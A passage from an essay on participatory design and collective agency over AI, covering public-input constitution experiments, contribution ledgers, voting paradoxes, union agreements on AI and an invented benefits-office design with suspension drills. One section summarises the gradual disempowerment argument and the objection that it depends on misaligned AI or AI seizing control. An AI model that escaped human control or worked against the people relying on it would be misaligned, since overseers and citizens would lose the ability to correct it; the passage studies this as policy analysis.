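The test is the most useful part of the proposal. Programmers keep tests for old faults so that they will notice if one returns. Mushkani would do the same for residents' complaints, so that the city would not have to rely on someone's memory of a workshop two years earlier. In the older workplace projects, participation usually stopped when the researchers left. A test could keep running after they left, as long as someone maintained it and acted on the result.

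Mushkani looked for this information in the documents of four participatory urban planning projects, including some of his own. Only one project's documents specified how participants were paid, and none fully recorded which contributions had led to which changes. He checked that the ledger's data format could hold sample entries, but nobody has yet tested the ledger in a working public service.

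### What the ledger would prove

The ledger would record what developers claim to have changed in response to a contribution. Digital fingerprints would show whether someone had later altered an entry, but not whether the original was true or complete. A developer could link a change the company had already planned to a convenient complaint from residents, and leave out awkward complaints.

Even if Anthropic had kept an honest ledger for its experiment, the entries would not have established cause and effect. An entry could have linked the public's statements on disability to a principle in the constitution, and that principle to the lower score for disability bias. But the two models differed in many principles, and the public's emphasis on impartiality might have lowered the score instead. To find out, the researchers would have had to train a third model without the disability principle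 and compare it with the other two.

The ledger would provide better evidence about behaviour over time. If the same test is run on each version of the image generator, an auditor can see whether wheelchair paths have disappeared again, whatever caused the original improvement. The claim that an improvement has lasted is narrower than the claim that the public shaped the system, and much easier to check.

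### Who would enforce it, and at what cost?

A voucher binds an organisation only if that organisation has agreed to honour it. A city could write such an agreement into its contract with a supplier and switch off its own consultation tool when a steward objected, but it could not make the developer withdraw the underlying model from anyone else. Mushkani accepts this limit and does not claim that the ledger is a legal instrument.

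The company that wants to release a general-purpose model is usually the one that would have to honour the voucher. Anthropic or OpenAI could promise to delay a release whenever a model failed a public test, but without a contract or a law, the company could withdraw the promise. Somebody would also have to choose the stewards. Residents of one neighbourhood might agree on a local organisation to represent them, but it is hard to imagine one that could speak for every user of ChatGPT.

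Mushkani does not estimate the cost in detail. Running the tests might be fairly cheap. If, for illustration, each new version of the model needed 200 tests, with five human ratings per test and three minutes per rating, the ratings would take 50 hours. At $15.50 an hour, the minimum that Huang and colleagues paid their raters, that would cost $775. Keeping the records, protecting people's privacy and organising the stewards' work would cost more. At workshops that Mushkani and colleagues held on participation in AI, one participant said monthly meetings were possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

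A delayed release could cost a company far more than any of this, so it might gladly pay for the record but refuse to grant the right to pause. The result would be a form of participation-washing in which the ledger documents people's contributions thoroughly but they have no power to insist on anything.

### Adding up opinions and deciding together

A more basic objection to both companies' experiments is that participants gave their views separately and researchers combined them. A group decides something when its members settle on a common aim and know that they are doing so. *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a legal study from May 2026, makes a related complaint when it describes Anthropic's process as a kind of majority rule. That is not quite fair to the voting formula, which can reject a statement that 86% of participants support. But the formula still combines separate votes, and this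 does not make the result a shared decision.

Combining separate opinions can even produce a position that nobody holds, a problem that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have analysed. Suppose three people vote on three statements about a chatbot:

| Statement | Anna | Ben | Carla | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It should answer every medical question in full | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
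| It should never give information that people could use to harm themselves | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full answers to some medical questions contain such information | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The majority's answers are inconsistent even though each person's are consistent. If the three of them talked, they would have to decide whether to limit medical answers or accept some risk, but voting on each statement lets them avoid that choice.

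Anthropic's high cutoff made a strict contradiction like this unlikely, because each statement that passed had the support of at least about four-fifths of the participants. A consistent person must reject at least one statement in a contradictory set, so if no more than a fifth of participants reject each statement, the set must contain at least five statements.

But principles that don't contradict each other can still conflict in a particular case. The public constitution says that responses should be both friendly and as objective as possible. If someone whose dog has just died asks whether she waited too long to call the vet, the most objective answer may not be the friendliest. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and acknowledge that resolving them in practice would need much more human input.

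### What deliberation would add

Advocates of deliberative democracy think that people should hear one another's reasons before they decide. In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people study and discuss an issue and question experts, often over several weekends. Members can discover that they misunderstood each other, change their minds or propose a compromise not on the original list. For example, OpenAI's participants could have heard the company's concerns about political manipulation and perhaps suggested a limit that both sides could accept.

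Huang and colleagues agree that discussion between participants could have produced a more reflective public voice. They describe Polis as an attempt to combine deliberation with voting, because participants write the statements as well as vote on them. This is more open than an ordinary survey, but a participant who disagrees with a statement cannot ask its writer what she meant.

Separate voting has advantages too. A shy person's vote counts as much as a confident person's. In the older participatory projects, users often deferred to the researchers, and staff were reluctant to criticise managers who were in the room. An assembly on AI could have similar problems, especially if the company whose model it was discussing chose the experts. Assemblies are also small, so most people would have to trust a decision that others had discussed on their behalf.

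Discussion alone does not give a group the power to carry out its decision. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, with 99 randomly selected members, recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion but had no power to make the change. Parliament called a referendum, and in 2018 about two-thirds of voters approved the change.

A referendum also adds up individual votes, yet most people accept the result as a collective decision. Voters know the question and the counting rule in advance, and the government has to act on the result. Anthropic's participants knew that their statements would help train a chatbot, but not which formula would select the statements or whether anyone would ever use the chatbot. Better discussion could have improved their constitution, but it would have been binding only if someone other than Anthropic had the authority to enforce it.

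## What would it take to protect collective agency by design?

A design team can write requirements that protect collective agency inside one organisation. For example, it can require that staff are able to suspend an AI system and still know how to do the work themselves. Such requirements cost money, and an organisation with competitors may drop them unless a contract or a law binds its rivals too. *Gradual Disempowerment*, published in January 2025 by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, makes one argument for accepting the cost.

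### The gradual disempowerment argument

Most discussion of catastrophic risk from AI concerns people who misuse it or systems that suddenly seize control. Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process that requires neither:

1. Companies and governments respond to people partly because they need them. Workers can strike, customers can buy elsewhere, and governments depend on citizens for taxes and soldiers.
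2. AI gradually becomes cheaper or better than people at most of this work, including making decisions.
3. Competition pushes each institution to replace people, even if its leaders would rather not.
4. Institutions then need people less and have less reason to respond to them.
5. The losses reinforce one another. People who no longer earn wages depend more on the state for their income, for example, just as the state comes to depend less on them.

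People can lose collective agency even when every AI system follows its instructions. For example, an employer's system may schedule work exactly as the managers want while the workers lose their influence over the managers.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gives a historical reason for the worry in an interview that Robert Wiblin published. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. He thinks democracy spread because countries were competing, and those that gave ordinary people schooling and political rights ended up with stronger armies and economies.

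*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to states that depend on oil revenue. A government funded by oil or by taxes on AI companies needs its citizens' work less. The paper goes too far by including Saudi Arabia and Oman among countries where most citizens are desperately poor. Many people there live comfortably but have little say in how their rulers govern, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Norway also earns a lot from oil but is still a democracy, perhaps because it had a strong parliament and strong unions before the oil money arrived.

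People might lose influence well before AI replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will first compete with teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams win because they are more efficient, even though their work no longer expresses what people value, important work could drift away from human values while people still have jobs.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from permanent disempowerment, in which people also have no realistic way to regain it. Designers can help decide whether an office will still be able to switch a system off, though they cannot control how much a government will need its citizens in 30 years.

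### Objections to the argument

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson thinks the most convincing versions of the gradual disempowerment argument depend on a more familiar danger, either misaligned AI (AI that doesn't do what people want) or a few people gaining power over everyone else. Honest and obedient AI systems could warn their owners that control was slipping away, and the owners would have good reason to act. People without jobs could live on taxes or on investments that AI managed for them.

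But owners may see the danger and still decide they have to stay ahead of a rival this year. Income from taxes and investments also depends on a state that enforces property rights and pays out the money. Someone whose work nobody needs cannot earn back lost savings, as a worker can today.

Davidson may be right that power would end up with a few people, but that would still be a loss of collective agency. If the owners of a few companies kept full control of their AI, workers and other citizens would have lost control over the systems they depend on.

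Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, so in their account society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to notice what is happening, organise and fight over it, which could slow or reverse the process. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

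The history of the British monarchy offers some support to both sides. The country's tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, although the king has almost no say in what it collects, so formal authority can outlast real power. But the monarchy lost that power amid open conflict. One king was executed after losing a civil war, and another was deposed in a revolution.

Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt that disempowerment is inevitable. But workers who organised in the past could withdraw labour that their employers needed. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that this need will shrink, resistance will become harder, so people have reason to secure their rights early.

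### From a missing value to four norms

The founders' 2003 list of twelve values includes the autonomy of individuals but not a group's ability to act together. Friedman and colleagues define accountability as being able to trace an action to a person, several people or an institution, so a group can be held accountable for a decision, but nothing on the list protects its ability to make one. They also write that their approach goes beyond the participation and democracy of participatory design, yet neither is on the list.

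A designer can add collective agency to the list of values and work down from it with a value hierarchy. Asking how people might lose the ability to change course helps identify the norms. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes one possible sequence. Institutions come to see human deliberation as a burden, so they delegate more to AI, and people then lose the skills they need to challenge the AI's decisions. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) similarly argues that institutions need people who can understand, repair, govern and improve their systems.

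This suggests that the people who work with a system or live with its decisions should be able to contest, suspend and replace it, and that the organisation should keep the skill to work without it.

### An illustration: the benefits office

In this invented example, an office receives 2,000 housing benefit claims a month. Twenty-five caseworkers used to decide 80 each, but an AI case handler now decides most claims. A joint board, elected by the staff and by claimants' organisations, oversees the system.

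| Norm | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and claimants can contest the system | A caseworker who cannot see the AI's decision reconsiders each contested claim within 10 working days. If 20 claimants or three caseworkers object to the same rule, the board votes on it within 30 days. | An auditor checks 50 contested claims a quarter and every group complaint |
| They can suspend it | The board can stop the AI by majority vote without the managers' consent, and caseworkers take over within one working day | Two unannounced drills a year |
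| They can replace it | The office can move its records and rules to another system within 90 days | A yearly trial on another system with 500 past claims |
| The office keeps the skill to work without it | Caseworkers decide a random 10% of claims without seeing the AI's answer | An auditor checks the monthly sample for errors and delays |

An outsider could carry out each of these tests, but the requirements don't yet fit together. Deciding 10% of the claims takes only two or three caseworkers, which is far too few to run the office during a suspension. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 claims are urgent because the claimants could lose their homes, and caseworkers deal with these first:

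| Caseworkers kept | Claims decided in a month without the AI | Claims left waiting |
|---:|---:|---|
| 3 | 240 | 1,760, of which 360 are urgent |
| 8 | 640 | 1,360, none urgent |
| 25 | 2,000 | None |

With three caseworkers, the board would hardly dare to use its power to suspend the AI. With eight, it could do so for a few weeks. With 25, the office could manage without the AI for good, but it would save no money on staff. The designers can calculate what each choice costs, but someone with political authority has to decide how long the office should be able to manage alone.

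The random sample also lets the office compare its caseworkers' decisions with the AI's. If the AI wrongly rejects one claim in 100, a month's sample of 200 has an 87% chance of including at least one wrongly rejected claim. If it wrongly rejects one in 1,000, the chance is 18%. That error rate would still harm two households a month, but on average it would take more than five months for such a claim to appear in the sample.

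### What the tests would miss

An office could pass every test and still leave people with little agency. Managers might quietly punish caseworkers who vote against the AI. A year without a suspension could mean that everyone is satisfied or that no one dares to object. Claimants who don't know they can contest a decision will not appear in the auditor's sample, so someone would have to find and interview people who were refused and never came back.

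An overall score could hide differences between the groups. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but acknowledges that the score does not show who has the influence or which decisions people can contest. If the caseworkers had a lot of influence and the claimants almost none, the average might look acceptable. The auditor should therefore report on each group separately.

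The tests also cover only one office at a time. If 100 offices use the same supplier, any one of them might be able to switch within 90 days, but all 100 would need a replacement at once if the supplier went bankrupt. The board has no power over the law that sets the benefits. Every office could still pass the tests even if a government wrote that law on an AI system's advice, with hardly any public debate.

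### A Scandinavian approach to AI

Researchers in the Scandinavian tradition have started to adapt participatory design to AI. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, set out five principles for doing so:

- Designers and users learn from each other.
- They explore several possible futures instead of accepting one as inevitable.
- They consider how AI will fit in with the tools and habits people already have.
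- They strengthen communities as well as individuals, and treat AI as a tool under people's control.
- They treat design as political and support democratic decisions, especially where power is unequal.

The approach is mainly for systems that developers build on top of general-purpose models. Elmqvist and colleagues see no realistic way for a community to take part in training the underlying model, which can cost more than a billion dollars.

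One of their five cases took place at the LEGO Group, where quality workers measure parts to detect production errors. The researchers visited the workplace, interviewed workers and held workshops. They learned that many errors involved nearly symmetrical parts, which are easy to measure in the wrong position. The workers tried several kinds of display and rejected augmented reality glasses. After further experiments, the team chose a display built into a tabletop. A worker puts a part on it, the AI recognises the part and its position, and arrows show where to measure.

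The workers helped decide which problem the AI should solve and how the interface should look, but the researchers alone chose the AI methods. Elmqvist and colleagues acknowledge that the case has no "deep democracy aspects" and that nobody evaluated the system over the long term. They argue that the system takes no skill away because workers could never learn to distinguish thousands of similar parts. This may be true, but workers who stop using the manuals may find it hard to go back to them if the system fails.

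In another of their cases, farmers host weather stations and receive local forecasts from a startup, which owns the stations and the data. A farmer who wanted to change supplier would presumably have to leave the data behind, so the arrangement would probably fail the benefits office's replacement test.

Elmqvist and colleagues conclude from their cases that people need unions, professional associations or similar organisations to secure lasting influence through separate projects. They note that they work in a country with strong unions and high trust in government. Designers elsewhere may find few such organisations to work with.

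### Designing recommender systems together

Recommender systems, which choose the songs, articles or products each person sees, usually have no organised users. *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies typically develop them. Designers think of an improvement, test it on existing data and perhaps show it to a small group. They then try it on users of the live service and measure whether people click, watch or buy more. The users are evaluating the design, often without knowing it, but only by measures the designers chose.

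Ekstrand and colleagues want the people a recommender system affects, including its users and the artists and authors whose work it recommends, to become full co-designers. They would help decide what the system is for and how to judge its success. Suppose musicians and listeners in one town want a music service to support the local scene. The company cannot learn this from clicks, which show only what each listener chose from the songs on offer. Co-designers could turn the aim into a measure, such as the number of local musicians who reach at least 500 listeners a month.

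This would give a group some influence over the choice of the system's purpose, which is often the most important decision. The proposal is for recommender systems that serve a social good, whose operators might welcome the new measure. But a commercial company might drop the measure as soon as it reduced revenue, and the musicians would have no contract to prevent this.

### Agreements on AI at work

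Unions can sign contracts that an employer has to keep. The data agreements of the 1970s mainly gave Norwegian workers information and a hearing, while some recent agreements restrict what employers may do with AI. In 2023 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. Their union, the Writers Guild of America, won these terms from the major studios:

- AI cannot count as a writer, and text it generates cannot count as source material. A studio therefore cannot use an AI draft to reduce a writer's credit or pay.
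- A company cannot require a writer to use AI, but she may use it if the company agrees.
- A company must tell a writer if material it gives her was generated by AI.
- If the union asks, each company has to meet it at least twice a year to discuss how it uses AI.

The agreement protects writers who have work but doesn't oblige a studio to hire anyone. According to the guild, the number of television writing jobs fell by 42% in the 2023–24 season. The strike and the studios' spending cuts probably explain much of this drop, so it is poor evidence of the AI terms' effect. But whatever the cause, a union whose members lose their jobs will find it harder to win the next agreement.

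Video game performers won a more collective right in 2025, after their union, SAG-AFTRA, had been on strike for almost 11 months. A company now needs a performer's consent to use a digital replica of her, and performers can suspend their consent to new material during a strike. If they couldn't, a company could use the replicas to keep producing new dialogue in the strikers' voices. This right resembles the benefits office's power of suspension, and it protects the strike, on which the union's bargaining power depends.

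There is also some evidence that unions can enforce such clauses. The news organisation Politico had agreed to give its journalists' union 60 days' notice of AI that would significantly affect their work, and to keep people in charge of AI used for newsgathering. In late 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had violated the agreement with two products, one that summarised live political events and one that generated policy reports for subscribers. The union could point to a specific duty and have a neutral person decide the case. But the ruling came more than a year after the first summaries appeared.

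In Germany, the law gives elected works councils rights over technology, so they don't have to negotiate them in each contract. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI no longer has to prove that it needs an expert, though it must still agree on the details with the employer, who pays.

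The strongest of these rights applies to monitoring, not to AI that takes over people's judgement. In January 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The staff used private accounts that the employer could not see into, so the court found no monitoring that required the works council's agreement. If a private insurer introduced an AI case handler that recorded each employee's work, its works council would have a much stronger case. The council might then use its power over the recording to bargain about the rest of the system. But fewer than half of German employees have a works council.

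All these rights belong to workers. People who watch the films, read the news or claim on the insurance have no say, and their interests may differ from the workers'. A claimant might prefer an immediate decision by AI to a caseworker's decision three weeks later.

### Can one workplace hold out against its competitors?

Competition is the main obstacle to protecting collective agency one project at a time. Suppose two insurers each spend €20 on handling a claim, and either could cut this to €16 by dismissing the staff who can take over from the AI. If one does so and lowers its prices, the other may lose customers until it follows. Even if the second insurer designed its system well and with the full support of its staff, it may be unable to keep that system.

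Elmqvist and colleagues reply that participation can save money. The weather startup learned in workshops that farmers distrusted its blurred, probabilistic maps, so it redesigned them before release. This is a good argument for consulting people early, but a company can get most of the benefit without giving anyone the power to stop the system.

Keeping skilled staff could also benefit the company by letting it carry on working when the AI fails. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* supports this view. But the company pays for the staff every month, while the failure may not come for years. By then, a competitor without such staff could have taken most of its customers.

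The benefits office is in a better position because its claimants cannot go to a rival. Its contract with the supplier could also give it the right to suspend and replace the AI. But budget pressure is a danger, since a finance ministry may ask why the office employs eight caseworkers when a neighbouring one manages with three.

A binding rule for the whole sector is a more direct answer. If both insurers have to keep enough staff to take over, both pay €20 and neither can undercut the other by dismissing those staff. The Writers Guild agreement works similarly, because it covers all the major studios. Such rules belong to the arena of national law and agreements, where a single design project has no authority.

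The European Union's Platform Work Directive applies this approach to companies that organise work through apps, such as delivery and taxi services. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. A human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and platforms must consult workers' representatives about automated systems. A platform with more than 250 workers in a country must also pay for an expert to advise those representatives. Regulators will have to watch how platforms carry this out, because a manager who approves 200 suspensions an hour isn't really deciding each case.

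The EU's AI Act treats systems that assess eligibility for essential public benefits as high-risk, and will require that the people who oversee these systems can override or stop them. The benefits office would have to provide a way to do this. But the Act lets the office choose who may use it, so the managers could keep that power for themselves and give none to the joint board.

Governments could also use taxes to make replacing people more expensive. If the second insurer's rival had to pay €4 in tax for each claim that AI handled alone, it would no longer gain by dismissing its staff. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* proposes that governments introduce a tax on AI use before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. But a government that came to rely on the tax would get more of its income from AI and less from people's work, which is the dependence the paper warns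 about.

Even a national rule may not be enough, because an insurer could move its claims handling abroad and a studio could commission scripts in a country without a writers' union. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* observes that when governments see AI as a source of national power, their critics can present any slowdown as weakness.

Accessibility became a standard partly because it had a precise test, a party that could be held liable, and an organised group that wanted it enforced. A law on collective agency could use drills and deadlines like the benefits office's as its test, and make employers liable. Unions could press for it on behalf of staff, but many claimants have no comparable organisation, and they can't go on strike.
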